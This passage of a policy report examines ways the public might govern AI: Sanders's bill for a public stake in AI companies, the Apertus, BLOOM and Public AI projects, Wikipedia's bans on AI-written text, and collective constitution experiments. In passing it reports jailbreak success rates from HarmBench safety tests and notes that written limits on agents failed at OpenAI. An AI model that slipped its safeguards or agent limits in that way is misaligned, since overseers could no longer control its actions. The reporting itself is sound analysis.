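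The public's directors could also vote against a safeguard. A tie would defeat a private director's proposal for stricter tests, just as it would defeat a proposal to drop existing ones. An administration that wanted to end Anthropic's limits on military use could try to do so through commissioners it was free to dismiss.

### Smaller stakes and stronger powers

Sanders's bill grew out of a more modest proposal by Bearer-Friend and Polcz, who wanted AI companies to pay a one-time tax in stock. They did not "envision a controlling interest" for the public, and they left the rate to politicians, who would have to weigh a stronger public voice against the risk of driving off private investment. They also considered giving the public a new kind of share with its own terms, such as guaranteed board seats. Sanders chose another of their options, which gives the public shares with the same terms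 as the company's existing ones. This is simpler, but it gives the public no special power over safety.

Reuven Avi-Yonah, a tax scholar at the University of Michigan, argues in *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?* that the main benefit of public shareholding is the power to regulate, and that the government should hold a golden share, which would let it veto specified decisions. Britain has used such shares to oversee privatised utilities, and the US government has one in US Steel.

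In the case of the dangerous model, a golden share could work better than half the ordinary stock. If its terms covered the release of any model past a certain threshold, the managers would need the government's approval before releasing one, and the other shareholders could not outvote the government. But Avi-Yonah does not say which decisions the share should cover, and a veto cannot make a company do something new, such as spend more on security.

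Avi-Yonah also doubts that the fund would produce the promised income. Sanders's office expects it to pay out 5% of its value a year, about $350 billion, or just over $1,000 for each American. But AI companies do not typically pay dividends, so the fund might have to sell shares to raise the cash. If it owned exactly half of a company, it would lose its guaranteed power to block shareholder votes by selling even one share.

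Voters might also blame the government for harm done by a company it partly owned, and Avi-Yonah fears that this would put politicians off investing. But the risk of blame might make them more careful, since officials with a veto could hardly claim that they had no say in the company's decision.

El-Sayed would give the public a majority on the board. His campaign plan, *First, Do No Harm* (Abdul for Senate), supports Sanders's 50% stake and adds that the public must appoint or elect "50%+1" of the directors at frontier companies. On a board of ten, those six directors could order a delay, pay for more testing or replace the chief executive without the votes of the other four. The plan would also turn every frontier developer into a public benefit corporation with a charter that puts safety before profit. It does not explain who would appoint the directors, or who could vote if the public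 elected them.

| Plan | Public's stake | Could it stop a release? | Could it order a new safeguard? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders's bill | Half of every class of stock | Yes, if the release needs a vote and the public has half the votes | Only with private support or low turnout |
| Bearer-Friend and Polcz's original tax | A minority; rate left open | Only with private support | Only with private support |
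| Avi-Yonah's golden share | A special share with a veto | Yes, if its terms cover releases | No |
| El-Sayed's plan | Half the stock and most board seats | Yes, by a board vote | Yes, by a board vote |

The government does not need shares to stop a model. Bearer-Friend and Polcz mention that orders from the executive branch recently forced Anthropic to take its Fable model offline. El-Sayed's plan includes a separate agency to test frontier models before release, much as the Food and Drug Administration reviews medicines. Gibbons (2026) reported in *Abdul El-Sayed calls for public ownership of AI* that El-Sayed's rivals in the Democratic primary proposed guardrails without public ownership.

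Sanders does not rely on ownership alone either. In September he and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at most intellectual tasks. According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, the bill would create a federal department that would have to approve advanced models before companies could deploy them. The department could order a company to disconnect or disable a dangerous system, and people who recklessly broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. The bill is a much more direct way to stop an unsafe release than public ownership. In the Senate on 2 December, Sanders called AI a "national emergency", according to The New Republic's *Bernie Sanders Declares AI to Be a “National Emergency”*.

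### Would the tax be legal?

The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property without just compensation. The law professor Ilya Somin argues in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* (2026) that taking half a company's stock is confiscation, whatever Congress calls it. The Supreme Court has ruled that even putting a cable box on a landlord's roof was a taking. Somin adds that if calling a seizure a tax made it constitutional, the government could take over a house the same way.

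Bearer-Friend and Polcz reply that taxes don't have to be paid in cash. In 1929 the Supreme Court let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells, which the state used to reseed the oyster beds of Chesapeake Bay. The court treated the shells as ordinary articles of commerce, and Bearer-Friend and Polcz think company stock belongs in the same category.

The bill's text, which came out after Somin wrote, requires the shares to be new. That helps Sanders a little, because no investor would have to hand over a share, but every investor would still own half as much of the company. The oyster case is also of little help on the question of control, because oyster shells carry no voting rights, and Somin's case rests partly on the fact that Sanders openly wants the government to gain power over the companies. The voting rights that would make the stake useful for safety therefore also make it look less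 like a tax. If the courts did call it a taking, the government might owe shareholders something close to the full $7 trillion.

Bearer-Friend and Polcz, who made the original proposal, expected one lawsuit claiming that the levy is an unconstitutional taking of property and another claiming that it is a "direct tax", which the Constitution requires Congress to divide among the states by population. They consider it far from certain which taxes that rule covers.

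### Favouritism and lost competition

Critics also expect politics to replace business judgement. American Action Forum warns that suppliers would compete to have the best relationship with the White House instead of the best product. *Government Ownership Isn't the Answer to AI Anxiety* (Huddleston and DeHaven, 2026), from the libertarian Cato Institute, adds that a regulator might be lenient with a company in which the government had a financial stake, and that officials could back the wrong company early, as they might once have backed MySpace or Yahoo.

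The bill answers the last point fairly well. The fund would own the same fraction of every covered company, so it would have little financial reason to prefer one of them, and the bill forbids using the fund's money to rescue a failing one. But the bill does not deal with favouritism towards the covered companies as a group. A safety law that cut the value of the whole industry by a tenth would cost the fund about $700 billion on paper, and people who had come to count on their yearly payment might oppose it.

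Huddleston and DeHaven also worry about free speech, because a government with half the votes could press a company to change what its chatbot will discuss. The bill does not confine the commission to safety in the narrow sense. Publishing the fund's votes would do little to prevent such pressure, since officials could apply it in a phone call.

The $200 million threshold could harm competition more than the critics suggest. For a start-up just below it, a few more sales would halve its investors' stakes, so it might limit its sales or struggle to raise money in the first place. American Action Forum is more concerned about directors with the same instructions sitting on the boards of rival companies, and doubts that the bill's ban on coordinating competitors would work.

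Its broader complaint is that public directors would slow innovation. Sanders would partly agree, since he has said that the American people "must have the ability to slow it down". Much of this dispute is about whether AI is moving too fast, which the design of the fund cannot settle.

### How much would citizens decide?

In June, Sanders told the Senate that workers, parents, teachers, artists, scientists and communities must decide the future of AI. Under the bill, their role would still be to elect the president and Congress, who would choose seven commissioners. The commissioners would choose directors, who would sit on company boards with private investors and supervise the managers. The bill doesn't provide for public votes on safeguards or a citizens' assembly. One of the seven commissioners would represent workers, chosen from a list that the Senate majority leader draws up.

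Bearer-Friend and Polcz thought that the public could have more direct control by electing the fund's board, an option Sanders did not take. They also considered giving the shares straight to citizens, each of whom would have a vote. They expected this to achieve less, because most small shareholders never vote and a single fund can put much more pressure on a company than millions of separate owners can.

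Sanders seems aware of the bill's limits, and told the Associated Press that it was "the best that we could do at the moment". The bill would give elected politicians a strong new position inside the AI companies. Voters who disliked how the commission used that position could read its voting record, but would have to wait for the next election to respond.

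## Can cooperatives, public laboratories and volunteers run AI under their own rules?

Sanders's bill would put public directors on the boards of privately founded companies. A few groups have instead built their own AI, or set the rules for using AI on a site they maintain, and can adopt safeguards without shareholders' permission. The best-known cases are Apertus, a Swiss public model; Public AI, a service that offers Apertus to ordinary users; BLOOM, a model built by volunteers; and Wikipedia.

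### Who decides what Apertus will do

Two Swiss public universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, released the AI model Apertus in September 2025 with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. They published the weights, training data, code and intermediate versions, so outsiders can inspect every stage of its development. A year later, people had downloaded Apertus more than four million times, according to Swissinfo's *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* The canton of Ticino is adopting it to translate administrative documents, some too sensitive to send to a commercial provider.

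The Swiss public pays for Apertus, but its scientists run it. *Rewiring Democracy Now* (N. Sanders and Schneier, 2026) reports that the project is largely independent of Switzerland's political institutions by design, and that its scientists want to keep making the decisions about their own work. This independence would make it hard for a minister to force them to drop a safeguard, as the Pentagon tried to do with Anthropic, and just as hard for Swiss voters to force them to add one.

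The team wrote a charter of eleven articles as its main statement of values, covering matters such as preventing harm, respecting privacy and keeping humans in control. It then asked 163 Swiss residents whether chatbots should follow each article. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) reports that an average of 97% of those with an opinion agreed. This is weak evidence of public consent, because few people will object to "preventing harm" when they aren't told what they would have to give up for it. A second task, ranking the articles by importance, was more informative. Factual accuracy came first, and preventing harm and human control also ranked high, but concern for long-term risks came near the bottom.

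To train Apertus on controversial questions, the team used Qwen3-32B, a model made by the Chinese company Alibaba, to score possible answers from 1 to 9 for how well they followed the charter. The team then trained Apertus to favour the higher-scoring answers. A foreign company's model therefore helped to interpret the Swiss charter. The team has said it will open the charter to a broader democratic process.

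Apertus did only moderately well in safety tests. One of them, HarmBench, measures how often a model helps with requests involving weapons, cybercrime and other harms. The larger version of Apertus helped with about 10% of direct requests and 36% of requests that used a jailbreak, a wording people had devised to get around refusals. Google's open-weight Gemma 3 did worse, at 29% and 54%. But a preview of EuroLLM, another fully open model, helped with only 5% and 9%, so openness alone does not explain Apertus's results.

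Hernández-Cano and colleagues left jailbreak protection to whoever runs Apertus as a service, because anyone who downloads the weights can train the refusals away. They put more effort into filtering the training data, removing toxic text, personal information and pages whose owners had opted out of AI training. This is sensible, since a user can't easily restore what a model never learned, but none of the three filters targets dangerous science.

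The team also manually questioned the model about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, among other subjects, and found nothing it thought would justify delaying the release. The same group built the model, tested it and decided to release it, much as a private company would.

### BLOOM and the limits of a licence

BigScience, a collaboration of more than 1,000 researchers, most of them volunteers, trained the AI model BLOOM on a French public supercomputer and released it in July 2022. The company Hugging Face coordinated the project. The researchers divided into working groups on subjects such as data, ethics and law, and drew up a licence intended to keep some legal control over the model after its release.

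The licence lets anyone use, alter and share BLOOM, but prohibits some uses, such as giving medical advice, predicting whether somebody will commit a crime, or producing text for others without disclosing that a machine wrote it. Anyone who passes on the model or an altered version must impose the same restrictions on the next user. The licence also reserves a right to restrict violators' use remotely, though nobody can do that to a copy running on a computer they do not control.

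Enforcing such a licence takes several steps, and any of them can fail. The licensor has to learn of a breach that may have happened on a private machine and find out who was responsible. It has to show that the output came from BLOOM or one of its descendants, which is difficult once others have retrained the model. Then it has to bring and pay for a lawsuit, perhaps abroad. A loose collaboration of researchers is poorly equipped to do any of this.

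The law is also less certain for licences on model weights than for licences on ordinary software. In 2008 a US appeals court ruled in *Jacobsen v. Katzer* that a person who breaks the conditions of an open-source software licence can be liable for copyright infringement. It is unsettled whether copyright covers a model's weights, which are computed in training rather than written by a person. If it does not, the licensor may have to rely on contract, which binds only people who accepted the terms, and someone who got the file from a third party may not have accepted them.

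The licence can still influence companies and universities that have lawyers and a reputation to lose, but it will do little to stop someone seeking help with a crime, who is already ignoring a much harsher law. The Apertus team chose not to restrict uses and published under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence.

A community has more control over material that it keeps itself. *AI as commons* describes Te Hiku Media, a nonprofit Māori broadcaster in New Zealand that collected 310 hours of recordings from 2,500 people in ten days. Te Hiku used its own hardware to train an AI model to help revive the Māori language, and it wrote a licence to stop others from using the data against the community. As long as the recordings stay on its own machines, Te Hiku can refuse requests for them, which is far easier than suing someone after they have misused the data.

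### Who governs Public AI?

Most people cannot run a model as large as Apertus at home. The Public AI Inference Utility runs it for them, through a website and a connection for software developers. (Inference is the running of a finished model to answer requests.)

Nathan Schneider, who advised Public AI's founders, calls it a consumer cooperative in *From AI rabbit holes to a warm den* (2026). But under Public AI's *Terms and Privacy*, users contract with Metagov Inc., an American nonprofit. The terms do not make users members or give them a vote, and Metagov may close any account for any reason. The clause that allows this, "Enforcement and Appeals", contains no appeals procedure.

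Users have some influence over Public AI. Its *About the Inference Utility* (2025) invites national communities to decide on the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. It also promises "public governance", meaning that the service's funding, choice of models and operating principles are open. This openness lets users see decisions they dislike, but in a cooperative they could also overturn them. Public AI depends on donated computing power, so its donors could restrict the service by withdrawing their support.

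Public AI's terms forbid malware, fraud, harassment, political campaigning and attempts to defeat a model's safeguards. Public AI can enforce these rules better than BigScience could enforce its licence, because requests pass through its system and it can close accounts. But it is a small nonprofit and acknowledges that it has had no formal security audit. A user it bans for asking Apertus to write malware can also still download Apertus the same day.

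Schneider has since founded the Inference Cooperative, which is much closer to a real cooperative. It began in September 2026 with a charter that gave Schneider all the power but required this to change once there were 50 members, which took about a month. Under the new charter, members can adopt binding policies and dismiss Schneider as general manager. According to the cooperative, dues start at $5 a month, and everyone gets the same allowance and the same say. Legally, it is still a project of Metagov.

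Inference Cooperative uses AI agents to help run its own systems. Its *Agentic systems* gives each agent a separate account, a defined job and limited access, and only a person has full control of the machines. Written limits can fail, as OpenAI's did in July 2026 when it meant to keep its agents apart, but a handful of agents is far easier to supervise than tens of thousands.

Another of its policies makes misuse harder to detect. Members who value privacy can choose models that run in encrypted enclaves, where even the cooperative cannot read their requests. This protects them from surveillance by their provider, but it also prevents the cooperative from searching those requests for signs of a planned attack. Members may well find this worthwhile, because they gain privacy while most of the risk falls on strangers.

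The members do not train the models they use. Many come from Chinese companies, which chose the training data and decided what the models would refuse before the cooperative existed.

### What Wikipedia's editors can enforce

Wikipedia's volunteers have gone further than any of these groups in turning a collective decision into an enforced rule. The nonprofit Wikimedia Foundation owns the servers and the name, and the volunteers write the articles and make most of the rules about their content.

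In June 2025 the foundation began a trial of AI-written summaries at the top of articles. Editors objected at once, and the foundation paused the trial within days. The editors did not own the site or have a formal veto over its software, but they were volunteers, and the foundation could hardly run an encyclopedia against their will.

Editors of the German Wikipedia then voted 208 to 108 in February 2026 to ban text created or edited with language models, in articles and on discussion pages. Repeat offenders can be permanently blocked, according to The Decoder's *German Wikipedia bans AI-generated content*.

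The English edition followed on 20 March with a ban on using language models to write or rewrite articles. Adair (2026), in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*, notes that the previous guideline had covered only new articles written from scratch. The vote was 40 to 2, according to Information Age, a tiny turnout for a site with tens of thousands of active editors. Reaching agreement had taken months. Tech Newsday's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content in articles, allows limited editing use* (2026) quotes an administrator who explained that editors had agreed on the need for change but rejected earlier proposals as too vague or too rigid.

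Wikipedia's volunteer editors finally voted for the safeguard partly because of their own workload, since they were the ones cleaning up AI-generated text. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* quotes an editor who said that reports about AI text were overwhelming the volunteers.

Rules are also unusually easy to enforce on Wikipedia, because the site records every edit in public, any editor can undo a bad one in seconds, and administrators can block the person who made it. But it is hard to prove that a machine wrote the text. Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026) explains that under the English rule, a suspicious style is not enough to punish someone, because some people write like a chatbot.

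The rule also has a gap, because editors may still use AI to translate articles from other languages if they follow the site's guidance. 404 Media has reported that some AI translations swapped sources or added unsourced sentences.

Wikipedia's editors were protecting the accuracy of an encyclopedia, where a mistake usually does limited harm before someone corrects it. Nobody can undo the release of a dangerous model in the same way. Wikipedia's rule also applies only to its own pages, so AI companies can still generate encyclopedia articles elsewhere.

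### How far behind is a public model?

The larger version of Apertus took about 6.74 × 10²⁴ calculations to train, roughly a third below the 10²⁵ threshold in the EU's AI Act and in Sanders's bill. The threshold in California's safety law is about 15 times what that model used.

Frontier developers passed these thresholds some time ago. The research group Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ calculations to train Grok 4, released in July 2025. That is about 75 times as many as it took to train Apertus, and Grok 4 is no longer at the frontier.

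Apertus's main training run used 6 million GPU hours (one GPU hour is one specialised chip running for an hour). Sanders and Schneier report that the Swiss AI Initiative, the research programme behind Apertus, received grants of 10 million GPU hours a year on Alps, the national supercomputer. At the efficiency of the main run, a full year's grant would allow about 1.1 × 10²⁵ calculations, and matching the computation used to train Grok 4 would take about 45 years. Even if Apertus had exclusive use of all of Alps's nearly 11,000 chips, it would need almost five years.

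The gap in money is smaller for a single model than for continued development. Sanders and Schneier put the computing for Apertus at between $36 million and $100 million at commercial prices, with experiments included in the upper figure. About 20 researchers worked mainly on Apertus for six months, and about 80 other people contributed. A rich country could afford the hundreds of millions of dollars that a leading model costs, but a frontier developer spends such sums repeatedly and has the income to keep doing so. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in $100 million about every 13 hours.

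International fundraising would narrow the gap only slightly. EPFL's *Apertus becomes the foundation model of Current AI's new chatbot* reports that Current AI, a partnership founded in Paris in 2025, has built an experimental chatbot on Apertus and is trying to raise $2.5 billion over five years for a public alternative to commercial AI. Anthropic's revenue over two weeks is more than that five-year target.

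An engineer at Artificialy, a Swiss company that likes Apertus and uses it for clients, told Swissinfo that the first version was about two years behind the best American models at release. Version 1.5, from July 2026, reasons better and can also interpret images, but it still trails other open-weight models on long tasks. Openness accounts for part of the gap. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore, which has built on Apertus, said that a truly open developer has to do without some data and that its model performs worse as a result.

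Apertus is also easier to govern because it lags behind the leading models. A less capable model is less useful to an attacker, so the team could publish it with little hesitation. The team has not yet had to decide whether to withhold a model whose release would make them famous.

### Could volunteers pool their computers?

If no public body can afford enough chips in one place, perhaps thousands of people could each contribute a few. This would be difficult because the chips have to communicate constantly.

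In ordinary training, every chip works on a different batch of data, and all the chips combine their adjustments to the weights after each step. The weights of a model the size of Apertus take up about 140 gigabytes. A link inside Alps can carry that much data in under six seconds, but a home connection that uploads 100 megabits a second would need about three hours for each of the many steps in a training run.

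Newer methods reduce the traffic. With DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, each site trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps and then sends only the overall change. The sites average their changes and start the next round from the result. In DeepMind's tests on small models, this worked about as well as ordinary training and needed 500 times less communication.

In late 2024 the company Prime Intellect used a version of this method to train a model with 10 billion weights across three continents. The run used roughly a hundredth of the compute of Apertus. Contributors supplied data-centre chips rather than spare laptops, because each site has to hold a whole copy of the model plus a good deal of working data. Several home computers could share one copy, but they would then have to go back to exchanging data at every step.

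Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the largest training runs conducted over the internet used about a thousandth of the compute of frontier runs. Compute for the internet runs was growing about twentyfold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. If both trends continued, the gap would close in about five years. That seems optimistic, because growth is easy from a very small base and each further jump requires more people to lend expensive equipment.

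Running a finished model is more realistic for volunteers, since a single machine can often handle a request alone. Belshaw's *An AI (compute) cooperative* describes co/core, whose members run models on one another's Macs instead of renting from a large provider.

Successful training would create its own safety problem. If a network's members voted to stop training a model that had become dangerous, those who disagreed could keep training their copies. Some methods split the model so that no participant holds all of it. This would help, but members would have to trust that nobody was secretly collecting the pieces.

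### Would a good public model restrain anyone else?

Schneier and Nathan Sanders want a public option for AI, modeled on proposals for public health insurance in the United States. They do not expect it to replace commercial models. Schneier on Security describes it as a baseline that private companies would have to meet or beat to win business. If a public service protected privacy, respected copyright and ran on renewable energy, a company that did none of these would have to offer something else to keep its customers.

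They also share the worry that Sanders's fund would tempt the government to go easy on companies it partly owned. They think Norway's stakes in oil companies have made its government slower to act on climate change. A state that runs a rival service but owns no stake in the companies has less reason to protect them.

This argument works best for qualities that customers notice and want. A Swiss canton that handles migrants' documents, for example, chose Apertus partly for confidentiality. But safeguards against catastrophe mostly protect people other than the customer. Few businesses choose a chatbot for its refusal to discuss pathogens, and someone planning an attack would choose the service with the fewest restrictions. Competition from a public model could even weaken these safeguards if companies decided that blocking harmless requests was driving customers away.

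A model also has to be good enough to compete. Liip, a Zurich digital agency, tested Apertus for answering citizens' questions but had not used it in any client project by September 2026. In the announcement of version 1.5 by the supercomputing centre CSCS (2026), Imanol Schlag, one of the project's three leaders, said that Apertus "is not about competing with frontier models from private companies".

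Trebor Scholz and Mark Esposito propose a more ambitious plan, a "solidarity stack" in which cooperatives, public institutions and communities own each layer of AI, from the data centres to the finished applications, and connect the layers through shared technical standards. In the Stanford Social Innovation Review, they argue that a democratic AI cannot just rent space from the large companies, because those companies control every layer.

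Scholz and Esposito have examples for most of the layers. Members of MIDATA, a Swiss health-data cooperative, decide together whether to let researchers use their records. In Kenya, a content moderator who challenged unsafe conditions at a Meta subcontractor helped start a cooperative of African tech workers. For infrastructure, they point to America's rural electric cooperatives, which began in the 1930s with federal support and still supply about 42 million people.

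The moderators in the Kenyan case face a danger that frontier developers' safety frameworks mostly leave out. They spend their days looking at violence and abuse so that AI systems can learn to filter it, and many have suffered serious psychological harm. If they owned the business, they could vote to limit their own exposure.

The electricity cooperatives are a weaker precedent for building models, because a model can fall behind within months while a power line lasts for decades. A cooperative that built models would have to keep raising new capital. Scholz and Esposito accept that many of these projects are small and experimental, and that coordinating them against global companies would be very hard. They propose no way for the stack to stop a frontier developer outside it.

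A modest public model may influence others more through the law than through the market. The Apertus team removed more than 2.5 million documents from old collections of web pages because their owners had since opted out. Sanders and Schneier know of no other developer that has done this. Regulators can cite Apertus when writing a rule that requires it, and a company that calls the rule impractical has to explain why a university project could follow it. Public laboratories could set similar precedents for safety by publishing tests and protections that others could copy. The Ash Center, a Harvard research centre, defines public AI to include regulating private companies like utilities, alongside publicly owned models and computing.

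## How could many people's judgement become a binding rule for an AI system?

The team behind Apertus wrote its charter before asking the public about it. A collective that wanted to govern an AI system would have to start with its members' views and turn them into a rule that the model follows. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that studies how the public can steer new technology, tried this in 2023 with about a thousand Americans.

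### From opinions to a constitution

Anthropic trains its models partly with Constitutional AI, a method that relies on a written list of principles called the constitution. The company normally writes the list itself, but *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which members of the public supplied it.

A survey firm recruited 1,002 adults who matched the US population by age, gender, income and region. The researchers screened out people who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it with family or friends, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. The filter is understandable, but it gave no say to people who have never heard of the technology and can still be harmed by it.

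Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote on short statements and add their own. The researchers supplied 21 statements as examples. Everyone had to vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on at least 30 statements before adding their own. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes but did not discuss anything with one another.

The researchers then removed duplicates, nonsense, abuse and anything irrelevant, which left 275 statements. They rejected "The AI should report illegal activity", for example, because a constitution can change how a model answers but can't give it a way to call the police. A demand for outside testing or a delayed release would presumably have been rejected for the same reason.

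To choose among the remaining statements, the researchers used a measure called group-aware consensus. Polis sorted the participants into two groups by how they had voted. For each statement, the researchers estimated the share of each group that agreed and multiplied the two shares. They then took statements in order, from the highest score down, until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution. The lowest score among the included statements was 0.723.

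Suppose 95% of the larger group and 70% of the smaller one agree with a statement. Its score is 0.95 × 0.70, or 0.665, so it fails, even though about 86% of all participants agree with it. If the same share of each group agrees, that share must be a little over 85% for the statement to pass.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process still involves "a kind of rule by the majority". This is true in that the outvoted are bound by the result, but the test is much stricter than a majority vote. It protects any minority large enough to form one of the groups, and it also makes safeguards that a sizeable group dislikes difficult to adopt.

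Finally, the researchers merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". In Constitutional AI, a model first criticises and rewrites its own answers using the principles, then trains on the rewritten versions. Next, it produces pairs of answers, and an AI judge picks the one in each pair that better fits a principle. Further training makes the model more likely to give the kind of answer the judge picks.

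### Did the public's principles change the model?

Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, one from the public and one from Anthropic. About half the ideas in the two documents overlapped. The public's version emphasized impartiality and making answers accessible to people with disabilities more than Anthropic's did, and more of its principles described what the model should do than what it should avoid.

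The two models did equally well on tests of knowledge and mathematics. The public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories tested, including disability. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence that the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer. However, the public's model declined more often to give an opinion on political questions.

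The researchers also asked people to chat with both models and choose the less harmful answers. The difference in scores was tiny, at 22 points on a scale borrowed from chess ratings, which means one model would win about 53 comparisons in 100. The paper calls this score "harmlessness" in one place and "harmfulness" in another, so it is unclear which model did better.

None of these tests measured whether the model obeyed the public's principles. *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet studied how closely a model trained this way follows any specific principle in its constitution. The public's constitution also left the model to decide what to do when two principles conflicted, for example when a helpful answer might be dangerous. A collective could therefore vote a safeguard into the constitution and still not know whether it had any effect.

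Anthropic treated the exercise as research. It later used one of the public's principles, on disability, in training a model that it released.

### What OpenAI accepted and refused

OpenAI's equivalent of a constitution is the Model Spec, a public document that describes how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) explains how the company compared the spec with the views of about 1,000 people in 19 countries.

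Without reading the Model Spec, each participant ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where opinions differ, and explained their choices. An OpenAI model then ranked the same answers by applying the Model Spec. Participants agreed with its ranking about 80% of the time, and most of the disagreement concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI acknowledges that a different model might have interpreted the Model Spec differently, which would change the 80% figure.

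Researchers and an automated system turned the disagreements into proposed changes, and OpenAI's staff decided which to adopt after considering the company's safety policy and product plans. They did not check with the participants that the proposals reflected what people had meant.

*Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), OwnYourAI's summary of the exercise, reports that OpenAI changed the Model Spec to make clear that a model may write political content for a broad audience, whatever the topic or politician, as long as the content does not exploit the characteristics of a person or group to manipulate them. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that OpenAI did not adopt two changes many participants wanted. It refused to allow more political content tailored to particular audiences because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale, and it put off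 allowing erotica for consenting adults until it had done more research and product work.

OpenAI was more cautious than the public on both points. If the participants' preferences had been binding, OpenAI would have had to loosen a safeguard against political manipulation. But the participants judged one answer at a time. They might have chosen differently if they had been asked to consider the effect of a campaign sending millions of personalised messages.

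In January 2026 OpenAI published more data from the same participants in *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026). The data include about 15,000 criteria for good answers, some written by OpenAI and others by the participants, who rated how much each mattered. In one prompt, a manager wanted to avoid hiring women without being sued. On average, participants wanted the model both to state a clear moral objection and to keep a neutral, non-judgmental tone. A shorter version of the data keeps only a few highly rated, compatible criteria for each prompt, and it includes neither of these criteria.

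Hitzig and colleagues present the criteria as a way to measure how far models differ from what people want, and stress that they do not represent OpenAI's views. OpenAI still has the final say over its rules. According to *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), anyone at the company can propose a change, staff from many departments approve the final version, and public feedback is one of several influences.

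OpenAI used this power again in October 2026, when it reorganised the Model Spec around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and minimising harm, as CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports. Thezvi's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* notes that the company also moved the rule about controlling side effects to a level where users can explicitly override it. The move may make little practical difference, because users could already do much the same, but the rule concerns what AI agents may do to the world around them, which is more serious than most of what OpenAI had asked the public about.

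### Advice and authority

*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) presents the Democracy Levels framework, which measures how much power an organisation has handed over. The framework is modelled partly on the levels of automation in self-driving cars.

| Level | What the public process does | Can the company override it? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | The company decides alone |
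| 1 | Gives advice when the company asks for it | Yes, freely |
| 2 | Produces a finished rule that takes effect by default | Yes, but only by a procedure or criteria fixed in advance |
| 3 | Makes a binding decision | No, unless the decision proves infeasible |
| 4 | Makes binding decisions that start automatically, for instance whenever a new model is ready | No, with the same exception |
| 5 | Also decides when and how the public will make future decisions | No, within the area handed over |

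Ovadya and colleagues place Anthropic's experiment at level 1. It could have reached level 2 if Anthropic had decided in advance how it would merge, reword, and accept or reject the statements, and level 3 if the company had promised to adopt the result. OpenAI's exercise also fits level 1, because OpenAI chose the questions and decided what to do with the answers.

Meta's Oversight Board operates at two levels. Its rulings on individual posts bind the company, which puts them at level 4, but its broader policy advice is only level 1. However, the board was never meant to represent the public, and the framework treats the quality of a process separately from its power. Ovadya and colleagues warn that giving more power to a process with uninformed or unrepresentative participants could bind a company to a bad decision.

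The exception for infeasible decisions at level 3 needs careful drafting. If the company alone decides what is feasible, it can still veto a decision by calling it infeasible. Letting an outside engineer or a court decide would be safer.

Ovadya and colleagues think the moral case for sharing power is strongest when a decision has serious effects on outsiders who cannot avoid them. One of their examples is the safety standard a model must meet before release. If a chatbot helped someone start a pandemic, people who had never used it would be harmed too. Anthropic and OpenAI, however, consulted the public mainly about how a chatbot should talk, and a customer who dislikes how one talks can often switch to another.

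A government could use its contracts to give a public decision some force over AI companies without owning them. *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes a council of 100 randomly chosen Americans who would train for three months and serve for two years. The council would choose three constitutions from those submitted by AI companies, researchers and members of the public who had gathered 100,000 signatures. A federal office would check the submissions and test models trained on them. Companies that wanted certain federal contracts would have to train their models on one of the three chosen constitutions.

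A company could escape the rules by giving up those contracts, though Frazier expects few to do so. In principle, the council could protect a limit like the one on mass surveillance that Anthropic refused to drop for the Pentagon. But the government would then have to keep buying models with safeguards it disliked, and the Pentagon's response to Anthropic suggests the government might try to avoid doing so.

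### When every option loses

Even a binding vote can fail to produce a clear decision. Suppose three members of a collective have to decide whether to release a new model, release it with limits on its use, or withhold it.

| Member | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Release | Limits | Withhold |
| Ben | Limits | Withhold | Release |
| Carla | Withhold | Release | Limits |

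If they vote on two options at a time, release beats limits because Ana and Carla prefer it. Limits beat withholding because Ana and Ben prefer them. But withholding beats release because Ben and Carla prefer it, so every option loses to another by two votes to one. This problem is called a majority cycle, and the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet described it in the 18th century.

Whoever sets the order of the votes can now choose the result. If the chair starts with release against limits, release wins but then loses to withholding. Starting with limits against withholding leads to release instead, because limits win the first vote and lose the second. Awarding points for each ranking produces a tie, because every option comes first, second and last once. The collective therefore needs a tie-breaking rule, and withholding the model until members agree is much safer than releasing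 it.

Carla's ranking causes the cycle. She prefers an unrestricted release to a limited one, perhaps because she thinks the limits would fail to stop criminals while making everyone else feel safe. If she ranked limits second, limits would beat both other options. The economist Duncan Black showed in the 1940s that cycles cannot occur when voters all place the options along the same line, from permissive to strict, and each prefers options closer to their own favourite. Many disputes about safety probably fit this pattern, but a vote that also involves cost, privacy and who gets access may not.

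In 1951 another economist, Kenneth Arrow, proved that no method of combining people's rankings of three or more options can satisfy a few modest fairness conditions in every case. A collective can still choose questions and voting methods that make such failures less likely. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) matches different kinds of decisions about AI with methods from social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions.

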